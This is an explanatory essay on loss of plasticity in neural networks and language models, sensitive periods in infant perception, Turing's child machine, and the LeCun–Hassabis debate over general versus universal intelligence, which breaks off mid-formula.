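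The example is artificial, as they acknowledge, but it shows that no measure of rank that ignores the task can determine whether a network will learn it. Their alternative, "optimization readiness", multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its reliability, meaning how large the signal is relative to the noise between batches of data. On Permuted MNIST and a slowly changing regression problem, it was more accurate than earlier measures at ranking saved versions of a network by their ability to learn. It needs labelled data from the new task, but on the regression problem it still ranked the versions well with only 0.1% of the validation data.

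A network can learn one new task readily but fail to learn another, so a claim that it has kept its general learning capacity needs evidence from a range of tasks.

### Restoring plasticity

If spectral collapse is the common problem, a remedy should keep many directions usable. Prakash and colleagues add an L2 penalty on large weights to the training objective, along with a term that rewards high effective rank in the layers' activity. They compare this combination, called L2-ER, with other methods on Permuted MNIST, the ImageNet pairs, Incremental CIFAR and Slippery Ant. In Incremental CIFAR, an image classifier starts with 5 categories and receives 5 more at a time until it has 100. In Slippery Ant, a simulated robot has to walk as the friction changes.

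| Method | Permuted MNIST | ImageNet pairs | Incremental CIFAR | Slippery Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Effective-rank term alone | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| L2 penalty alone | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Continual backpropagation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Layer normalisation with L2 | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Spectral regularisation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
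| L2-ER | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

On Incremental CIFAR, "kept" means that the network did better than one restarted from random weights whenever new categories arrived. Continual backpropagation failed this test, so it doesn't work in every case. The effective-rank term directly targets one of the supposed causes, but it worked only with the L2 penalty. Prakash and colleagues explain that the rank term protects only part of the Hessian and that the L2 penalty is needed for the rest.

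Lyle and colleagues focus on a related problem, in which a network fits new data but does worse on unseen examples than a fresh network would. They call this primacy bias and reserve "loss of plasticity" for a reduced ability to lower the training loss. Other researchers use "loss of plasticity" for both. In both cases, early experience leaves the network with features that don't suit the new task, and it fails to replace them.

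Their remedy, which they call re-warming, is to raise the effective learning rate again. After each update, the algorithm scales the weights back to their original size so that their growth doesn't slow learning. It also raises the learning rate from time to time, either on a schedule or when the loss suggests that the data have changed.

They first tried this on a small transformer learning addition modulo 117 from a fifth of all possible pairs of numbers. Such a network typically memorises its training pairs within about a thousand steps but may take far longer to learn the rule that lets it answer the rest, a delay known as grokking. Re-warming the learning rate could trigger this later learning at any point in training. It also improved generalisation in image classifiers whose training data grew over time, and in reinforcement learning. But the higher rate has to be temporary, because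 the network also needs small updates to refine what it has learned. A rate high enough to remove unhelpful old features may also damage useful ones.

Most of these benchmarks switch abruptly from one task to the next. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) suspected that this makes plasticity loss look worse than it would be in practice. They point out that a word such as "sick" acquires a new meaning while the old one is still in use. To imitate this, they blended consecutive tasks, for example by raising the share of new examples in the training data step by step from 0 to 100%. Plasticity loss was much milder when the change was gradual.

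In one explanation, a set of weights that works well for a task sits at the bottom of a basin in the loss. If the task changes slightly, the basin moves slightly and gradient descent can follow it. If the task changes completely, the weights may end up near a poor solution from which training can't easily escape. The proof assumes that each basin is smooth and bowl-shaped, which may not hold for real networks. Its only practical suggestion for a developer who wants to turn a general assistant into a radiology system within a week is to mix the old data with the new during the transition.

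### Language models

Hernandez-Garcia and his co-authors tested whether the problem occurs in language models trained on ordinary text. They used transformers with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, then started again from the first language with fresh text. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how fast its error fell. They then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese would remain new to the model.

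At first, more training in the other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. After enough cycles, it made Vietnamese harder. The two smallest models began to get worse straight after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated when the turn comes with the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning begins to deteriorate. A model ten times as large would last about 6.7 times as long. Larger models therefore get more training before the decline starts, but less of it per parameter.

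The effect was small. The largest model's score on the Vietnamese test had improved by just over 1.5% at its best, and the researchers describe the deterioration as relatively small compared with the differences between languages. They also measured each model against its own performance after the first cycle, so a model that fell below that level may still have learned Vietnamese much faster than a network with random weights. In the contract-sorting example, this would be like comparing the heavily trained model with its parent but not with the untrained copy.

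They also trained three of the smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these eventually got worse too. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. The later decline fits Liu and Mou's view that abrupt changes make matters worse, but the result also shows that a model can lose plasticity even when the task doesn't change during its main training. The switch to Vietnamese was still abrupt, and a gradual introduction might have gone better.

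None of the usual warning signs tracked the decline reliably, so it is hard to blame any one of them. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become almost inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the number of such units didn't rise after the fifth cycle, although its learning kept getting worse. The weights of the 106-million-parameter model shrank for a while as its learning got worse. The researchers didn't measure the Hessian, so these findings don't directly test spectral collapse.

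For larger models, the main evidence is *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* by Springer and colleagues (2025). According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, that paper found that 1-billion-parameter models did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pre-trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline beyond that point. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' own formula predicts that more pre-training starts to worsen results after fine-tuning at 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller models and about 9 trillion for the larger ones.

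The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The formula was fitted to models of at most 314 million parameters and has to be extrapolated by a factor of 22 to reach 7 billion, and any prediction well above 2 trillion tokens would have matched the result for the larger models. The mechanism may also differ. Springer and colleagues attribute the effect to weights that become more sensitive to changes of any kind, so that fine-tuning does more damage to what the model already knows. In the classic account of plasticity loss, updates have too little effect. Both problems make a model harder to adapt, but they would call for different remedies. For example, a higher learning rate might help with classic plasticity loss but do harm when the weights are too sensitive.

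Ren and colleagues, who distinguished collision from erosion in forgetting, also studied later learning. They fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on mathematics, then programming, then general questions, with 20 passes through each dataset, more than developers would normally use. Even so, the later tasks became only slightly harder to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few tasks in a row may therefore reduce a model's plasticity very little.

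Longer training had a clearer effect. Ren and colleagues trained models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed and saved versions along the way. Much as in the hospital example, later versions were slower to learn almost everything else the researchers tried, including mathematics, programming and how to answer general questions, but no slower to learn more PubMed text.

They trace part of the slowdown to the readout, the matrix w that turns a model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. Training signals have to pass back through the same matrix to reach the rest of the network. If g is the error signal at the output, the share that gets through is

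R = average of ‖wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

During PubMed training, R fell for the other three tasks and stayed fairly steady for PubMed. The readout was becoming tuned to medical text, and the same error on a programming problem produced a weaker signal inside the model. When the researchers restored the original readout before teaching the new tasks, the models recovered part of their ability to learn. Across models, tasks and saved versions, this reset tended to help more where R had fallen further (rank correlation 0.83).

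Some of the slowdown may still come from forgetting. The models had presumably seen plenty of mathematics and code in pre-training, so the later versions may have learned more slowly partly because they had lost that head start. Restoring the old readout might also restore some old knowledge along with the signal. The Vietnamese test is cleaner because the models had no Vietnamese to forget. This difference could help explain why Ren and colleagues found an effect after 100 million tokens, while Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula puts the turn for a billion-parameter model at 18,000 times as many tokens.

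### When learning from context fades

Long training can weaken in-context learning too. Singh and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data where a model could get the right answer either from examples in the input or from what it had stored in its weights. The models first came to rely on the examples, then gradually switched to their weights. The training loss kept falling during the switch, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed it.

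Losing in-context learning is different from losing the ability to learn by gradient descent. A model could become worse at using examples in its input but remain easy to fine-tune, or the reverse. Singh and colleagues found that L2 regularisation may help in-context learning last, and their early evidence suggests that it competes inside the network with the use of information stored in the weights.

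The same fading is less likely in a model trained on ordinary text. Singh and colleagues' models could eventually memorise everything they needed, whereas a large language model keeps receiving names, documents and problems that its weights can't contain. GPT-6 Astra's performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can be trained very extensively and still learn well from context. The risk may be greater when a developer fine-tunes a model for a long time on a narrow set of tasks whose answers the model can memorise.

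### Continual learning in late 2026

The evidence on plasticity comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. In the direct measurements above, the largest models had 3 billion parameters (Ren and colleagues) and 7 billion (Springer and colleagues). Larger size delays the problem, and a model that has learned from a broad body of text starts with many useful features for new tasks. But the decline on a constant mixture of languages suggests that ordinary pre-training doesn't make a model immune. It is reasonable to expect some loss of plasticity in frontier models after enough further training, but nobody can yet predict its size or timing from the small-network results. For example, a fall from 89% to 77% on pairs of photographs is little help in estimating how much more slowly a frontier model would learn contract law.

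Deployed language models mostly avoid the problem because their weights don't change during use. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers almost always use deep learning in two phases, first training the network and then running it with its weights fixed. This is still normal for general-purpose language models in late 2026. During use, a model adapts only through its input and any notes or state the surrounding software saves. To change the weights, a developer trains the model further and releases a new version, or a customer fine-tunes a separate copy.

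These methods cover much of what users want from a system that learns on the job. A coding assistant can read a project's files and keep a record of past mistakes. However, it has to fit whatever it needs into its input each time, and it doesn't get better at the underlying skill as a programmer does after a year on the same project. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still listed adapting to new codebases without long prompts among the possible future benefits of continual learning. Ren and colleagues expect future models to receive updates throughout their lives, but they present their readout reset as a diagnostic tool and don't offer a way to restore plasticity while preserving everything a model has learned since.

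If the radiology model learns contract law slowly, the supplier can train the parent model on contract law instead. The supplier then has two specialists, and the legal one has none of the radiology knowledge that the first gained in training. To combine both skills in one model, the supplier could retrain the parent on all the data together, but the cost grows with every new subject. Sutskever's "superintelligent 15-year-old", which is supposed to learn one job after another, would need a better way to keep learning than either of these.

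## The human infant as a general learner with few skills

A newborn baby can't talk, walk or count, but thirty years later it may be a doctor or a plumber. Most people would say it had general potential from the start. If a baby is a general learner despite having hardly any skills, then we can't measure an AI system's generality by its present skills.

The human infant is a clear counterexample, and so enough to refute the view that a general system must already be able to do many things. The example is less helpful for recognising a general learner. We can't detect a capacity for medicine by examining a newborn, but we expect babies to be able to become doctors because many earlier babies did. A new kind of AI system has no earlier generations, so its developers have to measure how much data and training it needs to learn each new skill.

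A baby could become a doctor or a plumber, but each takes years of training, and the years spent on one aren't available for the other. So although a baby could learn any one of a huge range of skills, it doesn't follow that one person could learn them all.

### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a machine on this model. He had introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and wanted to know how to write a program that played it well. Turing (1950) guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away, and he wanted a faster method.

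Turing reasoned that an adult's mind depends on its state at birth, its education and its other experience. A programmer could therefore write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the program would be easy to write, and teaching it would take roughly as much work as teaching a human child.

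Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and then try a different design. Turing compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He thought the process would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it.

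In this plan, the experimenter compares child machines by how well they learn, not by what they can do at the start. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, which came almost seventy years later. Turing also considered building a complete system of logical inference into the child machine, so the plan doesn't strictly require a blank notebook. A blank one would make the programmer's work easier, but a child program with a lot of built-in structure could still be a good learner.

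### What a newborn starts with

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

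Humans are a harder case because, as Zador acknowledges, we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. A spider's instincts show that evolution can supply finished skills, but not that it supplies many to human babies. Zador's examples of innate structure combined with learning are more relevant. When young rats first explore outside the nest, some of their brain cells begin to respond to particular places and so form a map. The tendency to form such maps is innate, but the content of each map depends on where the rat is. Zador suggests that children's brains may similarly have innate circuits for language, which allow them to learn the words and grammar of any language quickly.

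He also shows why the genome can't contain a finished brain. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each. Picking out the target of one connection from 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore need at least

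10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Specifying every connection in the brain would take roughly 600,000 times as much information as the genome could hold, even if every letter in it described the brain. The genome must instead supply rules for growing connections. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be useful, because only compact rules can pass through it and these may be more likely to suit many different tasks.

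One sign of such generality is that the visual and auditory areas of the cortex have similar wiring. Experiments on ferrets tested whether one area could take over the other's work. Soon after birth, surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. The auditory cortex then came to respond to visual input much as normal visual cortex does, according to Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*.

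But a neuron that responds to light doesn't necessarily help an animal to see. *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, 2000) tested whether it does, using ferrets with only one side of the brain rewired. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the ferrets first learned to go left when the normal side received a light and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers then presented a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left, responding to it as a light rather than a sound.

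A part of the cortex that usually handles sound can therefore come to support a simple visual behaviour. This is good evidence that experience helps determine what an area does, but much weaker evidence that any area could learn anything, because the surgery took place very early in life, the ferrets only had to treat a light as a light, and the connections from the thalamus to the cortex kept their original layout.

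Research on faces shows how easy it is to overestimate or underestimate what is innate. For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys were then shown photographs, they preferred faces to other things and could tell individual faces apart, whether human or monkey. The ability evidently didn't depend on having seen faces before.

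*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes an experiment that gives a different impression. Researchers wore masks while they looked after macaque monkeys for the first year of the monkeys' lives. Brain scans then showed none of the regions that normally specialise in faces, although the monkeys had developed regions for hands, bodies and scenes, which they had seen. The two results are compatible if a monkey can discriminate faces without a specialised region. Some early ability that guides learning seems to be innate, while the specialised regions that adults use need experience to form.

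### Infancy as a kind of pre-training

Even with this inheritance, human babies stay helpless for an unusually long time. One traditional explanation is that babies have large heads and mothers who walk upright have narrow birth canals, so birth has to come before the brain is mature. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, reject this explanation. They cite a comparison of 271 brain-development events across 18 mammal species, which found that the events happen in much the same order in every species and that human birth comes relatively late in the sequence. Brain imaging also shows that many adult brain networks already exist in newborns, and that babies' brains process what they see and hear within the first months.

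They propose that babies spend the helpless period learning a foundation model, which is a large model pre-trained on broad data that later training can adapt to many tasks. The learning would be self-supervised, meaning that the learner finds patterns in its own input, for example by predicting what comes next. This would suit babies because they know very few words before 8 months, so they can't learn much from adults who name things, and they can perform few actions that might earn a reward. Turing had noticed that a pupil whose teacher can only reward or punish gets no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Babies get far more information than that through their eyes and ears.

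On this view, a baby looks helpless because its brain hasn't yet connected what it has learned to actions. Cusack and colleagues find a parallel in simulated robots. A network that learns to walk by trial and error generally has to start again to learn to run, but one that first watches without acting can adapt to many movements afterwards.

The proposal is plausible but still a hypothesis. It predicts that the systems for choosing actions and sorting things into categories become involved only after the helpless period, which researchers could test with brain imaging. Macaques are a difficulty because their visual representations seem quite similar to ours despite their shorter helpless period. Cusack and colleagues also admit that babies may walk late partly because walking on two legs is hard. If so, the delay might have little to do with the benefits of learning first.

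They compare their theory with the psychologist Alison Gopnik's account of childhood, in which children explore and adults exploit what they have found. The model for this is simulated annealing, a method of searching for a good solution that initially accepts many changes for the worse. In the usual version, the probability of accepting a change that raises the error by Δ is

exp(−Δ/T)

where the "temperature" T falls gradually during the search. If Δ is 1, the algorithm accepts the change 61% of the time at a temperature of 2 but less than 1% of the time at 0.2. The early wandering makes it less likely to get stuck with the first decent solution it comes across. Both theories treat a child's lack of focus as an investment. Gopnik's doesn't say what kind of learning goes on, though, or predict that it changes when the helpless period ends. Re-warming a network, which Lyle and colleagues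 tried as a remedy for lost plasticity, is a bit like raising the temperature again.

Babies learn from very little data. Cusack and colleagues estimate that a baby hears about a million words a month. At that rate, it would need more than 100,000 years to hear the 2 trillion tokens that some of the models in the last section were trained on. They estimate that large models generally use tens of thousands of times as much data as babies do, and note that the models also use thousands of times as much energy as a baby does in its first year.

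These comparisons depend heavily on what one counts. The estimate for vision is one new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, or about 1.3 million a year. A baby can look at each object for several seconds while it moves or the light changes, so counting objects leaves out much of what the baby sees. The count also starts at birth, so it leaves out evolution.

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning that selects wiring rules over many generations. The inner loop adjusts a single brain during an animal's life. Training a network from random weights has to do part of what each loop does, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

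The closest match to a newborn would therefore be an untrained network whose architecture, learning rules and initial weights came from a very long search for fast learners. Random weights are a poor comparison, because evolution selected the newborn's wiring for its usefulness. A pre-trained model carries over far more detail than a newborn does. At two bytes per weight, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes, roughly thirty times what the whole human genome could hold. If Cusack and colleagues are right, a newborn is about to begin its pre-training and will have completed much of it by the age of one.

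The original argument still holds, since it requires only that a baby has few skills and can acquire many. But babies are no longer an example of general capacity arising from nothing, so we can't infer from them that a large network with random weights is already a general learner.

Chollet's definition takes priors into account, so applying it to babies requires an estimate of how large a prior evolution gave us. The prior is small if measured by the size of the genome, which is less than a gigabyte, but enormous if measured by the experience that went into selecting it, which Zador puts at the lives of quadrillions of individuals. The first measure favours the claim that babies learn more efficiently than machines, and it seems the better one for judging the baby itself. The second is more relevant to a developer who has to find an equally good starting point without copying ours.

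### Perceptual narrowing

Babies also have some skills that most adults around them lack. They can hear differences between speech sounds that don't matter in their own language, but they get worse at this before their first birthday.

Werker and Tees (1984), in *Cross-language speech perception*, tested babies from English-speaking homes on two such differences, one between two Hindi sounds that both sound like "t" to English speakers, and the other between two k-like sounds in Thompson, a Salish language of British Columbia. The baby sat on a parent's lap and heard a syllable over and over. When the syllable changed, a toy animal to one side lit up and moved, so the baby learned to look that way on hearing a change. A baby passed by reacting correctly to 8 out of 10 changes with no more than two errors. To avoid counting bored or uncomfortable babies as failures, the study counted a failure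 only if the baby passed an easy English test, "ba" against "da", both before and after.

| Babies who passed | 6–8 months | 8–10 months | 10–12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi sounds, separate groups | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 10 |
| Thompson sounds, separate groups | 8 of 10 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 10 |
| Hindi sounds, same six babies | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Thompson sounds, same six babies | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

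Only about 60% of the oldest babies completed the procedure, compared with 85% of the younger ones, partly because the oldest preferred to go and visit the toy. Those who finished might not have been typical, which weakened the comparison between separate age groups. Werker and Tees therefore followed six cooperative babies through all three ages and found the same decline. They also tested three babies of 11 to 12 months who were growing up with Hindi or Thompson, a very small sample because such babies were hard to find. All three could still hear the difference in their own language, which suggests that the decline depends on what a baby hears.

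Something similar happens with faces. Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson (2002), in *Is face processing species-specific during the first year of life?*, showed human and monkey faces to 6-month-olds, 9-month-olds and adults. Each participant saw a face they had already viewed next to a new one. According to Scientific American, adults and 9-month-olds looked longer at the new face when both were human but divided their time about equally when both were monkeys. Only the 6-month-olds gave any sign of telling individual monkeys apart.

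The test has the same limitation as any attempt to infer capacity from behaviour. A person who looks equally long at two monkeys may be unable to tell them apart or may not care which is new. Simpson (2011) found that babies of 4 to 6 months could tell sheep's faces apart and babies of 9 to 11 months showed no evidence of being able to, but adults could. Either the ability comes back, or adults find another way to do the task.

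Narrowing isn't universal, either. In *Perceptual Improvement of Lexical Tones in Infants*, babies from English-speaking homes heard two Mandarin tones, which are pitch patterns that change a word's meaning. English doesn't use pitch this way, but babies of 10 to 12 months told the tones apart better than those of 6 to 8 months. Some differences may be so easy to hear that babies don't need practice with them in speech.

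Where narrowing does occur, other abilities grow at the same time. Babies get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language as they get worse with foreign ones. Werker and Tees suggest that this helps them learn the language around them, because they stop attending to differences that never change a word's meaning. A child who fails the Hindi test at 12 months is about to start speaking English, so the loss of some sound distinctions does not mean that the child is becoming a worse learner.

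### Keeping and regaining old abilities

Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tried to find out how much exposure would prevent or reverse the decline. They brought American babies about 9 months old to a laboratory for 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. In each session, a Mandarin speaker read children's books to the babies and played with them. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English.

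The babies then took a head-turn test with two similar Mandarin consonants that English doesn't have. The sound changed in half the trials, and a baby responded correctly by turning when it changed and not turning when it didn't. A baby who turned every time would therefore score 50%. The babies who had heard Mandarin averaged 65.7%, and the control group averaged 56.7%. The Mandarin group didn't differ significantly from babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

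Five hours is very little exposure, although the two test syllables probably came up about 2,000 times. The gain lasted at least the 2 to 12 days between the final session and the test. But the study was small, and only 21 of the 32 babies who started it took the test. They took it only after the sessions, so although the researchers write that exposure reversed the decline, it could equally have prevented part of it.

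Video and audio-only recordings of the same speakers with the same materials had no effect. Kuhl and colleagues concluded that social interaction plays an important part in this kind of learning. It doesn't seem necessary for every kind of learning. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, babies of 8 to 10 months regained sensitivity to faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and 12-month-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home. *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy* used picture books of Chinese faces between 6 and 9 months to keep babies' sensitivity to those faces from declining.

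Lost perceptual abilities become harder to recover later. After a month of seeing either human or monkey faces, Sugita's monkeys could tell apart only the kind they had seen, and they had marked difficulty regaining the ability to distinguish the other kind. The macaques whose carers wore masks did see faces eventually, but their face regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys. *Theta brain rhythms index perceptual narrowing in infant speech perception* describes how human babies are already becoming less sensitive to the statistics of speech sounds by about 10 months. Adults who move abroad hear a new language all the time but still don't learn its sounds very well, even with extensive training.

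Facts like these suggest a sensitive period, a stage of development when experience has a stronger and more lasting effect than it does later. Many researchers use "critical period" for a stricter version, after which missed experience can never be made up for. It isn't settled which term fits speech sounds. The review *Phonetic perceptual reorganization across the first year of life* (2024) covers work in which researchers question whether the change is a critical period.

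The age at which people become worse at learning a whole language is even harder to pin down. *Social Mechanisms in Early Language Acquisition* (Kuhl, 2011) reprints a well-known graph from a 1989 study by Johnson and Newport, in which people who started learning a second language later were less skilled in it. The graph compares native speakers with people who started at ages 3 to 7, 8 to 10, 11 to 15, and 17 to 39. Since the last group spans more than twenty years, the graph can't show a sharp cutoff in adulthood. Adults may also do worse partly because they have less time for the new language or can rely on their old one, so their lower final skill doesn't directly measure a lower capacity to learn.

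### Sensitive periods in artificial networks

Biologists usually explain the end of critical periods by chemical changes in the ageing brain. Artificial networks have no such chemistry, so if they also have critical periods, something else must be able to cause them.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), researchers trained an image classifier on blurred pictures, to imitate what a child with cataracts would see. After a certain number of passes through the data, they switched to clear pictures. The network recovered if they switched early enough, but if they waited too long, its final accuracy stayed lower however long they continued to train it. The blur did lasting harm during the early phase in which a normal network improves fastest.

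*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a network with two inputs, like a pair of eyes. Normally the network learned to use both equally. If the right input was blurry at the start of training, the network kept relying on the left one, even after 180 more passes through clear data. Its accuracy fell much less than its use of the right input, because one good input was nearly enough for the task. A tester who looked only at accuracy could have missed most of the damage.

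Both effects of early blur also depend on depth, the number of layers in the network. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduces critical periods in networks whose layers only multiply and add, and attributes them to depth and the structure of the data. A simple case shows why depth could matter. Suppose the output is

y = a₁a₂x_L + b₁b₂x_R

where x_L and x_R are the left and right inputs and each pathway has two weights. Gradient descent changes a₁ in proportion to a₂, and b₁ in proportion to b₂. If early blur has left both right-hand weights at 0.01 while the left-hand ones have grown to 1, the same error signal changes a₁ a hundred times as fast as b₁. With three weights in each pathway, the ratio would be ten thousand. With only one, it would be 1, and the right-hand input could catch up easily. Once the left pathway has removed most of the error,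 there is also little signal left from which the right one could learn.

Competition of this kind fits Kuhl and colleagues' explanation of narrowing, which is that learning one language commits a baby's brain to that language's sounds and so interferes with the perception of other languages. On this account, early learning would narrow later learning whether or not the brain also loses plasticity with age. The network results show that this is possible in principle, but they can't show how much of the narrowing in babies comes from competition and how much from chemistry.

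Early blur can sometimes help learning. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, a network trained only briefly on blurred pictures at the start learned broad categories better, and kept the advantage when it moved on to finer ones. Newborns also see poorly, which may direct their attention to large shapes before small details. The length of the blur and the later task probably explain much of the difference between this result and those in which early blur was harmful.

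The blurred network is a better model of a child with cataracts than of a child who hears only English, because cataracts remove information from everything the child sees, while the English baby hears clear speech without any Hindi. A closer AI comparison for the English baby is a network trained on good but narrow data, such as a language model fine-tuned on radiology reports. The damage from blur may also be less permanent than it looks. More of the same training didn't repair it, but methods that restore plasticity, such as replacing little-used units or temporarily raising the learning rate, might do better.

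### From infants to AI systems

A language model in use is in some ways the opposite of a newborn, because it starts with a very wide range of skills and its weights no longer change. A newborn is more like AlphaZero before training, which could become a champion at chess, shogi or Go, much as a baby could become a doctor or a plumber, although AlphaZero's range was far smaller.

An adult doctor is a better comparison for the hospital's radiology model. She may not be able to repair a boiler, but that doesn't mean she couldn't learn. To measure how much learning capacity she had lost by specialising, we could compare her progress as an apprentice plumber with that of a school-leaver who had never trained for anything. She might be slower, if only because she is older. Both would be far ahead of a newborn, who would first need years to learn to speak and hold a spanner. The doctor, school-leaver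 and newborn correspond to the radiology model, its general parent and the untrained copy in the contract-sorting example. Even Sutskever's imagined 15-year-old would have spent its childhood learning.

Narrowing also applies to specialised AI systems, but selectively. A person who takes up Hindi at forty can learn thousands of words and still confuse the two sounds that a 6-month-old can tell apart. If a network behaves similarly, it may learn most new tasks quickly but have lasting trouble with a few that depend on distinctions it no longer makes. Tests that covered only the first kind of task would overestimate the system's remaining capacity to learn, and tests that covered only the second would underestimate it.

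Humans and neural networks differ mainly in what they can recover. Babies recovered some lost abilities after a few hours or weeks of the right experience, but adults recover less, and nobody can return to the age of six months to hear the sounds they missed. A developer who has kept an earlier copy of a network's weights can go back to it and add the missing data before the network specialises.

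## General intelligence and universal intelligence

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether humans have general intelligence. Many people would say that humans do, and would point to a baby's ability to become a doctor or a plumber as proof.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. In *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, Sullivan quotes him explaining that people can only think of problems they can grasp, so they are general across all the problems they can imagine and don't notice the rest.

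Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kind of data it learns from, but argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory.

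Hassabis was describing what AI systems could learn in principle, not claiming that current ones match people. A month later, at Davos, he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

On the podcast, LeCun used chess as his example, saying that humans "suck" at it because they lack the speed and memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis answered that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, since he has a finite memory and limited time for each move, but that his play is still incredible for a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. Hassabis also found it amazing that people had invented chess.

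LeCun developed his side of the argument in the February 2026 paper on specialisation that he wrote with Goldfeder and two others. They discuss two common reasons for calling humans general: an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly, and humans can specialise in almost any occupation. Goldfeder and colleagues object that both arguments are circular, because they define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it. This is a fair objection to relying too heavily on the infant example. Humans devised both medicine and plumbing, however different the two look, and presumably wouldn't have kept an occupation that no human could learn.

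Goldfeder and colleagues use Carlsen as their main example. Many people consider him the greatest chess player ever, yet computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that some animals can do things that humans can't do well, such as finding their way by echolocation.

The example shows that humans are far from the best possible chess players, but less about generality, because a general learner doesn't have to be the best at everything it learns. Carlsen's strength is a skill, whereas the brain's ability to learn chess at all, though chess played no part in its evolution, is evidence about its learning capacity.

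Changing the rules of chess would be a better test of generality. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player under new rules, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. AlphaZero falls between the two, because it would need the new rules and another training run, but no new chess knowledge from its programmers.

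Despite this reply, the Carlsen example still shows that if "able to learn chess" means able to reach the level of the best programs, no human can do it, even with a lifetime of practice.

### The definition of universal intelligence

Hassabis's distinction relies on a term that Legg and Hutter had defined precisely. Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and others. The definition involves an agent, which can be a program, a person or anything else that acts, and an environment that sends it observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

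The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

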